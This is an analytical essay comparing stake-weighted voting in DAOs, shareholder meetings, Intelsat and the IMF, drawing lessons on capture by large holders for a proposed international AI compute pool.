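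Even two points a week, if it lasted a year, would leave a project with only about a third of the deposits it would otherwise have had. Voting shares alone seem unlikely to have so large an effect. Small holders may be leaving projects that were already struggling, and because the index counts only votes cast, it rises as soon as they stop voting.

The paper's check on this uses free token handouts ("airdrops") at 138 DAOs to predict concentration, but it offers limited reassurance. The relationship with growth was still curved, but its low point moved from a concentration of 0.67 to about 0.17, which is below the average. Taken literally, this means more concentration would go with faster growth in a typical DAO. Projects also use airdrops to attract users, which could raise growth even if voting made no difference.

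The paper found a clearly negative link between concentration and growth only when the three largest voters cast less than half of the votes, which complicates the critics' case. When they cast at least half, as they did in about four fifths of the observations, it found no significant link. This fits the theory that holders with very large stakes avoid harming the organisation because they would bear much of the damage themselves. If the theory is right, a contest for control may do more harm than control by a settled majority.

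*Systematizing DAO Governance* found no robust link between concentration and the total value of a project's tokens. Among 28 DAOs with actively traded tokens, the correlation was −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. Projects with more delegates (a correlation of 0.55) or more token holders (0.61) were worth more. But successful projects attract more holders, so this doesn't show that broad ownership made them successful.

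Concentration didn't predict returns either. In a sample of 27 DAOs, changes in Bitcoin's price explained 25.9% of the monthly variation in token returns. Adding concentration and the number of delegates raised this only to 26.2%.

The two papers measure different things, so they don't flatly contradict each other. If buyers know that a project has a domineering large holder, they will pay less for its tokens from the start, and the price needn't fall any further. The total value of the tokens is a better test, but with only 28 DAOs the study would probably have missed any correlation weaker than about 0.5. It also compares concentration in October 2026 with returns going back to 2021, when different people may have held the votes.

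Neither paper checks whether large holders voted for proposals that served their own interests. A project can lose deposits because a competitor offers better interest rates, and a large holder can take money from a project even while it grows, so evidence of capture has to come from particular votes.

### A $24 million vote at Compound

In July 2024 a trader known as Humpy won a vote to move about $24 million out of the treasury of Compound, a DAO that runs a lending service. Humpy led a group called the Golden Boys, which wanted Compound to invest its COMP tokens in a product the group had created. Members had rejected a request for 92,000 COMP in May, according to ForkLog. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* reports that a second attempt failed in mid-July.

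The third proposal asked for 499,000 COMP, almost 5% of all COMP in existence. Voting opened late on a Thursday and ran through the weekend. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024).

Low turnout helped Humpy, but some of Compound's delegates were paying attention. Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to the DAO, had warned them about the proposal, and several well-known delegates shared his concerns. Only 57 accounts voted, but they cast about 13% of all COMP, three times the turnout of the median DAO on Tally. The vote easily met the quorum of 400,000.

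Lewellen linked the campaign to five accounts holding 230,333 COMP in total. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* puts the linked holdings at 325,000 COMP, or 3.25% of all COMP. If the linked accounts voted all of those tokens in favour, the remaining votes were 64% to 36% against the proposal, and the linked accounts needed about 2.8% of all COMP to overturn that margin. The proposal would also have failed without the five accounts Lewellen identified. On either estimate, holders of 2–3% of all COMP decided the vote on what to do with 5% of it.

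It is less clear whether this was capture. Humpy denied that it was stealing, because the money would go into an arrangement that limited what the Golden Boys could do with it. Under the proposal, published as Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), they could invest or withdraw the money only with the DAO's permission. But one delegate, the trading firm Wintermute, pointed out that the DAO couldn't withdraw the money by itself. It would have to vote for a withdrawal and then trust the Golden Boys to make it.

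One of the people Humpy had named as guardians of the funds said he hadn't known about the vote. He described the group as self-serving but doubted they meant any harm. The head of Compound's growth team thought the DAO could get much better returns elsewhere. At the very least, a group had used its votes to send the DAO's money to its own product on terms that most other voters rejected.

A deal stopped the payment, which the voting rules had allowed. Two days after the vote, Humpy agreed to cancel the proposal in return for a new investment product that the DAO would control, according to CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024). They had time to make the deal because Compound's software waits before it carries out a decision. Unchained's *Compound Governance Attackers Agree to Cancel Proposal in Exchange for Staking Product* notes that the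 payment might have given Humpy enough COMP to influence later votes. The 499,000 tokens alone would have been more than a quorum.

COMP's price fell by nearly 7% after the vote and rose by 5.6% after the deal. Investors may have thought the proposal was bad for Compound, but DAO tokens are so volatile that moves of this size are weak evidence of this.

The same kind of delay had hurt Compound three years earlier. In 2021 its members approved a faulty software update that began giving tokens to people who shouldn't have received them. *Systematizing DAO Governance* recounts that any repair had to go through the same slow voting process. A pool that trains AI models could face the same delay if it needed a vote to shut down a model that was behaving dangerously.

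### When nobody was watching

In November 2023, someone tried to take the treasury of Indexed Finance, which ran cryptocurrency investment funds. The organisation had lost about $16 million to a hacker in 2021, its developers had stopped work, and its members hadn't voted on anything since mid-2022. But its software still worked, and it had around $100,000 left.

An attacker bought Indexed Finance tokens and made an untitled proposal to send themselves the whole treasury. Members had two days to vote. The quorum was 400,000 tokens, each worth less than a cent, according to Binance's *Indexed Finance's Crypto Treasury Narrowly Escapes Governance Token Attack* (2023). At that price, enough tokens to meet the quorum would have cost less than $4,000.

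According to Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO*, someone noticed the proposal and demanded money from the attacker to keep quiet. The attacker apparently refused, so the blackmailer told Laurence Day, a former contributor to the project. Day alerted 30,000 followers on social media, and a few hours later the proposal narrowly failed, which saved the treasury.

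A second attacker soon tried the same thing. One of the founders offered the attacker $10,000 to go away and threatened to destroy the whole treasury otherwise. The attacker asked for $17,000, then took the $10,000 with four hours left. Indexed then gave up on token voting. According to The Block's *Indexed DAO to distribute remaining treasury after defeating hijack attempts* (2023), control went back to the founders, who planned to give the remaining money to victims of the 2021 hack.

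Other DAOs were less lucky. At Synthetify, an attacker proposed a payment of about $230,000 from the treasury, voted for it and received the money before other members noticed (Blockworks, *DAO on Solana loses $230K after ‘attack proposal’ goes unnoticed*). At Build Finance, a large holder disabled the chat features that would have alerted more members, then won control of the DAO's software and took about $470,000 (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *BuildFinance DAO project treasury drained after "hostile takeover"*).

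These are clear cases of capture, but they don't show how common capture is. Reporters are much more likely to write about a stolen treasury than about a large holder who votes sensibly for years. Most of the attackers were outsiders who bought votes, not established large holders who had gradually taken over, and at Compound the established delegates led the resistance. A DAO with a few large, attentive delegates might be safer from this kind of attack than one with thousands of small holders who never vote, though it would depend more on those delegates being honest.

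### What is peculiar to tokens

Token holders are usually anonymous. Of the 48 DAOs in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, only two check who their voters are. Anonymity makes it easy for one holder to pose as several. The Block reports that in a 2022 dispute at Balancer, a holder known as Humpy used several accounts to control more than half of the votes. Anonymity also hides conflicts of interest and makes it hard to enforce any rule that gives large holders fewer votes per token, such as quadratic voting. But identity checks can reduce participation. At Goldfinch, one of the two DAOs that use them, less than 1% of tokens are registered to vote.

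Buyers can also get votes quickly. In a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, ten of the attackers had bought large numbers of tokens on the open market. At Aave, another lending project, one user bought many tokens and held them only during two votes. The members of a compute pool could prevent such purchases by requiring each other's consent to any sale, but a pool whose tokens traded freely on a blockchain, as Bittensor's do, would be vulnerable to them.

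Many people buy tokens hoping to sell them at a higher price. They keep the tokens on exchanges, lend them out or give the votes to an intermediary in return for income, and may never use the service that the DAO runs. Someone who plans to sell next month has little reason to study a decision that will matter in three years. A university that needs a pool's machines every week would have more reason to follow the pool's decisions, so a turnout of 4% is probably a poor guide to how many universities or governments would vote.

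In many DAOs, software carries out decisions automatically. At Synthetify, no treasurer had to approve the payment, and nobody could refuse it. In a compute pool, staff would have to transfer the money or hand over the machines, which would give them a chance to object and members a chance to go to court. But if the founders let software release a model's weights or allocate chips automatically after a vote, those decisions could still take effect at once.

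## What happened in shareholder voting

Shareholders have voted by stake for far longer than token holders, and under laws that limit what a large holder can do with its votes. Each share usually carries one vote. Each also earns an equal part of any payout, so a holder's influence matches what it stands to gain or lose.

Few shareholders attend meetings. Some weeks before a meeting, the company sends all shareholders a list of matters to be voted on, such as the election of directors, executives' pay and the choice of auditor. Each shareholder can then tell a representative, called a proxy, how to vote. Most people own shares through a broker, which passes on the papers and collects their instructions. Without instructions, the broker may still vote the shares on routine matters such as the choice of auditor, but not on directors or mergers. Votes on pay and on most shareholders' proposals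 do not bind the board.

### How many shareholders vote

Broadridge, which handles voting for more than 1,000 American brokers and banks, publishes figures for individual and institutional holders. Institutions include pension funds, insurers and the managers of investment funds. The first two columns below come from its *ProxyPulse* (2025), and the last is calculated from them.

| Holders, 2025 | Share of all stock owned | Share of their own stock voted | Share of all votes cast |
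|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 29.0% | 28.0% | 13% |
| Institutions | 71.0% | 76.6% | 87% |

Shareholders overall voted about 62% of their stock, compared with 4.3% of tokens in the median DAO on Tally. But individuals lost more than half of their potential influence by not voting. Their turnout had been the lowest in nine years, but it probably rose a little in 2026. They owned 6 billion more shares than the year before and voted 2 billion more, according to *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026). That is about a third of the added shares, slightly above their previous turnout of 28%.

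Institutions vote at high rates partly because regulation effectively requires many of them to. Their turnout therefore doesn't show that large holders will study the issues without being required to.

Quorums can also make turnout look higher than it is. The average quorum in 2026 was 84%, according to Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings* (2026). But shares that a broker votes on the auditor count towards the quorum even if their owner gave no voting instructions.

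### Which individuals vote, and why

*Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2021) provides the best evidence on individual shareholders. It uses anonymous voting records for 46 million American accounts, covering nearly 18,000 company meetings from 2015 to 2017. Only 7 million of those accounts voted at all in those three years. At a typical meeting, 11% of individuals' accounts voted, but they held 32% of individuals' shares because larger holders voted more often.

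Turnout rose with the share of the company that an account owned:

| Share of the company owned | Accounts that voted |
|---|---|
| Up to one billionth | 2.7% |
| One billionth to one hundred-millionth | 3.4% |
| One hundred-millionth to one ten-millionth | 6.4% |
| One ten-millionth to one millionth | 9.1% |

A one-millionth stake in a $100 billion company is worth $100,000, which is a lot of money to most people but almost never enough to decide a vote. People with large holdings might vote more because they are more interested in business, so Brav and colleagues also followed the same accounts over time. When an account doubled its stake in a company, it became about 0.6 percentage points more likely to vote there, a modest but real effect compared with the average voting rate of 8–9%.

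Individuals also voted more when more was at stake. They voted 46% of their shares on mergers and acquisitions, compared with 31% on proposals in general, and they voted more at companies that were doing badly. All of this fits the theory of rational apathy, but the theory also predicts that the smallest holders would hardly vote at all. Some of them voted even at companies where one institution owned more than half the shares, so nobody else could affect the result.

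Brav and colleagues explain this with an extra term, which in the notation used earlier gives

$$p_i \times G_i + d_i > c$$

where $d_i$ is whatever satisfaction holder *i* gets from voting itself. They found that shareholders were more likely to vote if they lived in counties with high turnout in the 2016 presidential election. This suggests that some people are in the habit of voting, though the same people may also find it easier to keep up with the news.

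Small inconveniences had large effects on turnout. Some companies began sending a one-page notice instead of the full set of papers, and the notice didn't let people vote by post or telephone. Among account holders who had never chosen how to receive their papers, turnout fell from about 9% to 6%. The whole fall seems to have come from people who had voted by post or telephone the year before. Their turnout dropped by 45 percentage points, while people who had voted online carried on as before.

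Individuals still matter as a group. Brav and colleagues recalculated the results of contested proposals without individuals' votes and found that 122 that had passed would have failed, and 39 that had failed would have passed. Removing the votes of the three largest index fund managers changed about as many results. In close votes, individuals tended to help the company's management, so higher turnout among small holders wouldn't necessarily restrain whoever runs the organisation.

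### Fund managers who vote other people's shares

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 of the largest American companies. Savers own the fund, but its manager normally votes the shares. This concentrates voting power further, because one manager can vote the shares of millions of small savers.

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known as the "Big Three", manage most of this money. *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2022) estimates that at the end of 2021 they held a median of 21.9% of the shares in S&P 500 companies and cast 24.9% of the votes. Their share of the votes is larger because they vote all their shares and other holders don't.

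In *The Specter of the Giant Three*, Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) projected that the three managers would cast 34% of S&P 500 votes by 2028 and 41% by 2038. They assumed that the trend in the managers' holdings would continue and that other holders would vote 73% of their shares, the average from 2008 to 2017. So far, the managers' share of votes seems to have grown more slowly than projected. The median rose only 0.7 points, from 24.2% in 2017 to 24.9% in 2021, while their holdings grew by 2.4 points. Other shareholders were probably voting more of their shares than the projection assumed.

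The law professor John Coates calls this "the problem of twelve". In a 2018 paper he warned that about a dozen people at the largest fund managers could soon have practical power over most American public companies, and he worried that they would use it too much.

Bebchuk and Hirst worry that large fund managers will use their voting power too little. Suppose the holder of 10% in the earlier contractor example is a fund manager that charges its savers 0.05% of their assets a year. If the better contractor wins, the savers gain €10 million, but the manager's fees rise by only €5,000 a year. With a one in four chance of being decisive, the manager can expect an informed vote to bring in an extra €1,250 a year. The vote costs it €20,000, which would take 16 years to recover. A large holder can therefore be rationally apathetic too, if most of the gain goes to somebody else.

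Fund managers also have reasons not to annoy the people who run companies. They want those companies as clients, and Bebchuk and Hirst add that fund managers fear a political backlash if they seem too powerful. Shareholders as a whole rarely reject directors. In 2025 directors received 91.8% of the votes on average, and only 2% failed to get a majority.

Defenders of the Big Three say that the three often vote differently from each other, and that few votes are close enough for them to decide. Bebchuk and Hirst reply that the three firms' votes are significantly correlated and can decide the most important contests, such as fights over board seats. Directors also dislike losing a large shareholder's support even when they win, so they may give way before any vote.

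These replies make a good case that the Big Three influence companies, but a weaker one that they control them. There is even less evidence of capture, since the main complaint about them is that they leave managers alone. An AI pool could have a similar problem if, say, one national agency voted on behalf of forty universities. The agency might be more of a threat to the universities if it approved whatever the pool's director proposed than if it took over the pool.

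### Giving the votes back

Some fund managers now let savers choose how the fund votes their part of the shares. Vanguard (2026) reports that 507,000 investors used its scheme in 2026, up from 82,000 the year before. Investors pick a general policy once and the fund applies it, so they don't have to study each proposal. Randall reports that more than 900 funds offered this choice by the middle of 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier.

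The number of participants has grown quickly, but their effect on votes is still small. Vanguard's participants held $151 billion of the roughly $4 trillion eligible for the scheme. By value, 28% of their choices were for Vanguard's own policy, which would have applied anyway, so they had moved less than 3% of the eligible money to a different policy. The most popular choice, with 38%, was to vote as each company's board recommends. Vanguard plans to extend the scheme to all its US equity index funds in 2027.

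ExxonMobil has tried something similar with people who own its shares directly. Those who sign up have their votes cast automatically as the board recommends, unless they override this standing instruction. They can exclude contested board elections and major deals. In September 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, allowed the company to offer this arrangement.

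A scheme like this raises turnout, but it also gives the board a block of votes. In 2025, shareholders voted about 62.5% of all shares on average. If holders of another 10% signed up to follow the board, its opponents would need 58% of the other votes to win, instead of just over half. The new voters would vote without reading anything, which is Buterin's objection to paying people to vote. An AI pool that offered automatic voting would do better to let members choose among several advisers, as Vanguard does, than to make the pool's own managers the only option.

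### Shares with extra votes

Some companies give their founders shares that carry more votes than ordinary ones. If each founder's share has $k$ votes and every other share has one, founders who own a fraction $f$ of the company have a majority when

$$kf > 1 - f, \quad \text{or} \quad f > \frac{1}{k+1}$$

If the founders' shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founders need just over 9% of the company to hold a majority of the votes. With 1,000 votes per share, as in Bostrom's illustration for an AGI company, they need about 0.1%.

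Two of the companies that build frontier AI, Meta and Alphabet, have a class of shares with ten votes each. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta with less than 14% of its shares, so the other shareholders couldn't outvote him on anything that needed an ordinary majority. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had a little over half the votes, but neither had a majority alone, so the other shareholders could decide the result if the two disagreed.

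Outside shareholders keep trying to end these arrangements. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (2026) counts eight such proposals in 2026 and finds that they had strong support from public shareholders. But the founders' extra votes also count on these proposals. If all Meta shareholders voted and Zuckerberg opposed such a proposal, it would get at most 39% of the vote. Even a 26% result would then mean that two thirds of the other votes were in favour.

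In seven other proposals in 2026, shareholders asked companies to publish voting results separately for each class of share, which would show how outside holders had voted. The founders would have kept all their votes, yet the proposals averaged only 17.3% support. A compute pool could publish its results both by stake and by number of members, so that everyone could see when one large member had outvoted all the rest.

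Under a plan Anthropic announced in 2023, a trust holds a special class of shares that can elect a majority of the company's board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. A large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, so investors keep some control over the trustees, who are meant to be independent of them.

### What small holders can block

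Minority shareholders have most power when a decision needs more than a majority of the votes cast. In October 2025 shareholders of Core Scientific, which runs data centres, rejected a takeover by CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. A shareholder with only 6.2% led the opposition, according to *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026). American mergers like this one usually need a majority of all existing shares, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. Low turnout, which normally helps a large holder get its way, therefore made it harder for the board to sell the company.

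Opponents also defeated a buyout of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, in the same month. The investment firm Blackstone and the company's founders wanted to buy out everyone else, and already had most of the votes. But the deal also needed a majority of the votes held by shareholders outside the buying group, and those shareholders turned it down.

The TaskUs rule addresses capture more directly than a cap on votes would, because a large holder loses its votes only on decisions where it has a conflict of interest. Blackstone and the founders could still outvote everyone else on ordinary business. In the four-state pool, A would keep its 40% when the members chose an electricity supplier, but B, C and D would decide whether to sell machine time to one of A's companies.

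### What company law adds to the vote

A shareholder who loses a vote can still go to court. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, directors must act carefully and in the interests of the company and all its shareholders, not just the ones who elected them. A controlling shareholder also has duties to the other shareholders when it does business with the company. Shareholders can sue for their own losses, or they can sue the directors on the company's behalf, in which case any money recovered goes to the company.

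These protections have recently weakened. Since March 2025, a Delaware company can shield most deals with a controlling shareholder from challenge if either a committee of independent directors or a majority of the other shareholders' votes approves them. It needs both approvals only when the controller is buying out the other shareholders. Texas now lets listed companies require shareholders to hold a stake of up to 3%, or $3 billion at a company worth $100 billion, before they can sue on the company's behalf.

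Disclosure helps shareholders find out that something is wrong. Listed companies must publish audited accounts and report their dealings with directors and large shareholders. In May 2026 the SEC proposed cutting the reporting duties of many public companies (Ahmadi, 2026, *2026 Proxy Season*). The proposal would also reserve the strictest reporting category for companies with at least $2 billion of publicly traded shares, up from $700 million.

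Shareholders may also lose some of their power to raise objections. A federal rule requires companies to put qualifying shareholders' proposals on the ballot. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed abolishing the rule and leaving the matter to state law and each company's own rules (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). If the rule is abolished, shareholders could keep their votes but find it harder to get a vote on issues the board wants to avoid.

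Shareholders in a listed company can also sell their shares. Brav and colleagues found that individual shareholders were more likely to leave a company after voting against its management, especially in elections of directors. Selling limits further losses, but if the share price has already fallen to reflect what a controlling holder has taken, the seller doesn't recover that loss.

A treaty body or a token body would lack several of these protections unless its founders wrote them in:

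| Protection in company law | Treaty body | Token body |
|---|---|---|
| Directors must serve all the owners | Board members usually follow their own governments' instructions | Large holders and delegates often have no clear legal duty to the rest |
| Minority holders can sue | National courts often can't hear the case, so members need a tribunal named in the treaty | Holders may not know whom to sue, or in which country |
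| Interested parties can lose their vote on a deal | Only if the treaty says so | Hard to enforce when holders are anonymous |
| Regular disclosure | Depends on the treaty, and security may be a reason for secrecy | Votes and payments are public, but the people behind them often aren't |
| Owners can sell | Members can usually withdraw, but may not get their money back | Holders can sell at once if there are buyers |

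The largest gap in a treaty body may be that the states' representatives owe no duty to the other members. A company director who approved a cheap contract for the shareholder that appointed them could be sued, but State A's representative on the pool's board would be doing their job by getting the best deal for A. To address this, the founders could add independent board members, or they could make A abstain on contracts with its own companies and let the other members take disputes to arbitration.

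Giving members a way out would be harder in a compute pool. If State D wanted to leave the four-state pool, the others would have to find up to €500 million to repay it, although the pool would already have spent the money on buildings and on chips that were losing value. D could instead sell its stake to another government, but few would want 10% of a pool that D was leaving because State A ran it for its own benefit.

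## What happened in international bodies that weight votes by money

Rational apathy explains a good deal about token holders and small shareholders, but much less about governments, which are few, know each other and nearly always vote. In the larger bodies, small countries share a representative. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that can't pay their foreign bills, 25 directors cast the votes of 191 members. When a large payer dominates such a body, it is more likely because other members depend on it or lack its expertise than because they don't vote.

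Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill uses as his model, shows both problems. One of its members also began with a majority of the votes and later gave it up, which is rare.

### Intelsat's first rules

Intelsat began in 1964 under a temporary treaty, reprinted in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member had a quota that set both its share of the costs and its votes. Forethought puts the American quota at 60.1%, but the treaty's 19 quotas add up to 100% only if the American one is 61%.

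| Members | Votes in 1964 |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom, France and West Germany | 20.6 |
| Other European members | 9.9 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 |

The quotas were based on estimates of telephone traffic. Long-distance calls within a country counted too, which raised the American share because it included calls to places like Hawaii. New members diluted everyone's votes, but together they could hold no more than 17%, so the American share couldn't fall below 83% of 61%, or 50.6%.

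The United States could win an ordinary vote alone, provided that other members holding at least 8.5 votes attended. Fourteen kinds of decision needed at least 12.5 votes from other members as well as the American votes. These included the type of satellite, the budget, the prices charged to users and the larger contracts. For some decisions about the first satellites, the number of votes needed from other members fell to 8.5 if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days.

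The United States had insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan in the negotiations to balance the Europeans, as Forethought recounts. The three countries had exactly 8.5 votes between them. With their support, the United States could hold a meeting even if every European boycotted it, and could pass some important decisions after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them.

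Even under the stricter rule, the four allies needed only four more votes, which Italy and Switzerland could supply. Britain, France and West Germany couldn't stop them without help from most of the smaller European members. As Intelsat grew, the rule protected Europe even less. Once newcomers had their full 17%, the United States could get all 12.5 extra votes from them, without any European support. A pool that sets a threshold to protect particular members should check whether the threshold will still protect them after others join.

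In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The United States may have preferred to compromise, or the others may have given way because they knew they would lose, but the voting record doesn't show which.

The United States also had influence that didn't depend on votes. A private American company, COMSAT, cast the American votes and managed the whole satellite system. It drafted the budgets, recommended which satellites to build and evaluated contractors' bids. The members had to approve any contract above $500,000, but they relied on COMSAT's evaluation.

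The treaty gave the other members some help in checking COMSAT's work. COMSAT had to supply any information a member's representative needed, and experts nominated by other members could help assess designs if COMSAT agreed to the choice of experts. In the four-state pool, State A would have a similar advantage if one of its companies ran the data centre and wrote the safety reports.

### Why the United States gave up its majority

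The 1964 treaty obliged the members to negotiate permanent arrangements, and talks began in 1969. The United States could have kept its majority by stalling, because the old treaty stayed in force until a new one replaced it.

American officials had decided by then that they couldn't keep so much control. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of internal position papers from November 1968, explains their reasoning. The United States had already proposed that no country have more than 50% of the votes. It also wanted important decisions to require a two-thirds majority, which would have preserved its veto as long as it had over a third of the votes.

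The Europeans wanted a rule that would prevent Intelsat's three largest members from imposing or blocking a decision, even together. American officials concluded that a permanent veto was "not obtainable". They also advised against proposing weighted voting for the conference itself, because they expected other countries to resent the proposal and treat it as proof that the United States meant to dominate Intelsat.

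The officials saw two ways for the United States to give up its veto. It could accept fewer votes, or keep its votes and accept a rule that one or two members couldn't block a decision by themselves. They much preferred the second, because the United States would keep its full voting strength for passing proposals and could almost certainly find the two allies it needed to block one. They also hoped to get something in return, such as keeping COMSAT as manager for several more years.

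The talks took 27 months, according to the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Washburn led the American delegation for the last part of the talks. The United States eventually accepted fewer votes and a rule against small blocking groups, but COMSAT kept most of its management role for another six years.

Intelsat's new rules took effect in 1973 and appear in the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). Votes depended on how much each member used the satellites, but no governor on Intelsat's board could cast more than 40%. The other governors divided any excess equally, so the smallest gained most relative to their existing share. If the United States accounted for 52% of use and there were 19 other governors, each would receive about 0.6 of the 12 excess points. A governor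 with 1% would then have about 1.6%, while one with 10% would have about 10.6%.

An important decision passed if at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes approved it, or if all but three of the governors did, however few votes they held. With 40% of the votes, the United States could always block the first route but not the second.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
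| American share of the votes | 61%, and never below 50.6% | At most 40% |
| To pass an important decision | The United States needed another 12.5 votes, or sometimes 8.5 | It needed at least three other governors and two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors |
| To block one | The United States could do it alone | It needed three other governors |

Washburn thought COMSAT's managers accepted the change partly because they expected the American share to fall anyway. Intelsat grew from 69 members to 79 during the talks. American use of the satellites was growing, but Washburn recalled that everyone expected the other members' use to grow faster.

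The United States also wanted other countries to join willingly. Gleason, an American telecommunications official, later described Intelsat as a counterweight to the Soviet Union's lead in space technology. Intelsat would have served that purpose poorly if developing countries had seen it as an American company with foreign customers. A satellite network also needs a ground station in each country it serves, and a government can refuse to allow one.

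Some Europeans wanted to launch regional satellites, but they relied on American rockets until Europe's Ariane flew in 1979. A diplomatic paper published by the U.S. State Department describes how the United States planned to use this dependence. The United States would interpret the new treaty as requiring supporters of a regional system to persuade two thirds of the member countries that the system wouldn't seriously harm Intelsat. According to the paper, this would limit an earlier American promise to launch European satellites. The United States could therefore give up votes and lose less control than it seemed to.

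Something similar happened when Intelsat became a private company in 2001. In 1984 President Reagan had decided to allow competing international satellite systems. The new companies complained that Intelsat often paid no tax and was immune from lawsuits (Hecker 2005, *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry*). Many of Intelsat's owners were also the national authorities that decided whether competitors could enter a market. People inside Intelsat also favoured privatisation because decisions among governments took too long.

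The United States had lost its majority in Intelsat decades earlier, but it still had the world's most valuable telecommunications market. A U.S. Senate report describes a bill that would deny Intelsat direct access to that market until it privatised. Intelsat announced its decision to privatise in 1999, before the law passed, so it is hard to say how much difference the threat made.

### Would an AI body face the same pressure?

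MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would also start with temporary rules and an American majority. But several of the things that led the United States to give up its majority at Intelsat might be missing.

Votes in the permanent Intelsat followed use, so a member's share fell as others used the satellites more, whereas MacAskill's plan ties votes to equity, and the United States would keep its 52% however much other countries used the AI. Unlike a satellite network, an AI model also doesn't need a ground station in every country. American negotiators in the 1960s expected their lead in satellites to shrink, which made it easier to promise to share control later. Forethought points out that the United States would be less willing to agree to that if its lead in AI were growing.

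Competition may matter even more. In *Renegotiating the World Order*, Lipscy finds that some international institutions change much more than others because they face more competition. Intelsat's members, for example, could threaten to build regional satellites. Members of MacAskill's project would promise not to train frontier models anywhere else, and Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC would ban such training worldwide. A ban like this might make AI safer, but it would also take away smaller members' best way to demand better terms.

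The smaller founders' hold over the supply of chips would give them an advantage that Europe lacked in the 1960s, but it might not last. They would be safer if the treaty ended the American majority on a fixed date, even without a new agreement. Under Intelsat's temporary treaty, the majority would have continued if there was no new agreement.

### The IMF's 85% rule

The United States has kept its veto at the IMF for 80 years, although its share of the votes has roughly halved. Each member has a quota, which determines how much it pays in and most of its votes:

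$$\text{votes}_i = b + \frac{\text{quota}_i}{100{,}000}$$

Here the quota is in special drawing rights, an accounting unit worth about $1.40, and $b$ is the number of basic votes every member gets. Basic votes make up 5.5% of the total, so each member has about 1,450. Tuvalu gets 25 votes from its quota, and basic votes bring its total to nearly 1,480. The American quota is about 33,000 times Tuvalu's, but the United States has only about 560 times as many votes.

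Basic votes are a large gain for Tuvalu but hardly affect who controls the IMF. The founders gave each member 250 basic votes, which together made up about 11% of all votes in the 1940s. Quotas then grew while basic votes stayed the same, and by the 2000s basic votes were down to about 2% of the total. A 2011 reform fixed basic votes as a percentage of all votes.

Most IMF decisions need a simple majority, which the United States can't reach alone with its 16.5% of the votes. But changes to quotas and amendments to the IMF's founding treaty need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block either one. No other country can do this alone, though the members of the European Union could if they voted together.

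The IMF originally required 80% of the votes to change quotas. As the American share fell towards the 20% needed for a veto, members raised the threshold to 85% in 1978 so that a smaller share could still block a change. At Intelsat, by contrast, the United States lost votes and then its veto.

The veto has delayed reform. In 2010 the members agreed to move about six percentage points of the quotas to emerging economies, including China. The change needed American approval, which Congress didn't give until December 2015.

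In 2023 the governors approved a 50% increase in every quota, again subject to consent from members with 85% of the total. The increase would add permanent money without changing anyone's share. The governors also asked for proposals by June 2025 to realign the shares, but in 2025 the members postponed the realignment and asked for guiding principles first. China still has about 6% of the votes, although its economy is around a sixth of the world's.

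The IMF has a formula for what quotas should be. It gives half the weight to the size of a country's economy and the rest to its openness to trade, how much its foreign payments vary, and its reserves. But members use the result only as a guide, and those with too large a share have little reason to vote for a smaller one. Lipscy told Stanford News that the IMF had redistributed votes several times but the defeated powers of the Second World War were still underrepresented (*Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*). An AI body could likewise keep its founding balance of power long after other countries had caught up.

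The United States can use its veto only to block IMF decisions. When it wants the IMF to do something, it often just asks, and the IMF has good reason to listen because it may need American consent for its next increase in funds. In October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, urged the IMF to say more about trade imbalances and spend less effort on lower-value work, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). He said the IMF already had sufficient resources and warned that it risked being "sidelined" if it didn't speak up about the imbalances.

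### Do seats and votes bring loans?

The best evidence that influence affects funding comes from comparing what countries receive when they have more influence and when they have less. *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* (Kaja and Werker, 2010) looked at developing countries on the World Bank's board. The largest shareholders always have a director. Most other countries belong to groups that share one, and in many groups the members take turns filling the post.

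Kaja and Werker found that countries received about twice as much from the World Bank's main lending arm while they were on the Bank's board, or roughly $60 million extra on average. They found no significant effect at the arm that lends to the poorest countries, which allocates much of its money by formula.

Votes alone can't easily explain the extra lending. A director casts the whole group's votes, whichever country he or she comes from, so a country that takes over the post adds no votes to the board. Kaja and Werker thought informal influence was the more likely cause. Directors see each other constantly, hear about projects early and may be reluctant to oppose a colleague's loan. Some countries may also push for their turn when they are planning to borrow, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

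Large shareholders seem to influence IMF loans too. The UN Security Council has ten temporary members, and the United States often wants their votes. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2015) examined up to 314 IMF loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Temporary members received loans with about 30% fewer conditions, such as requirements to cut spending.

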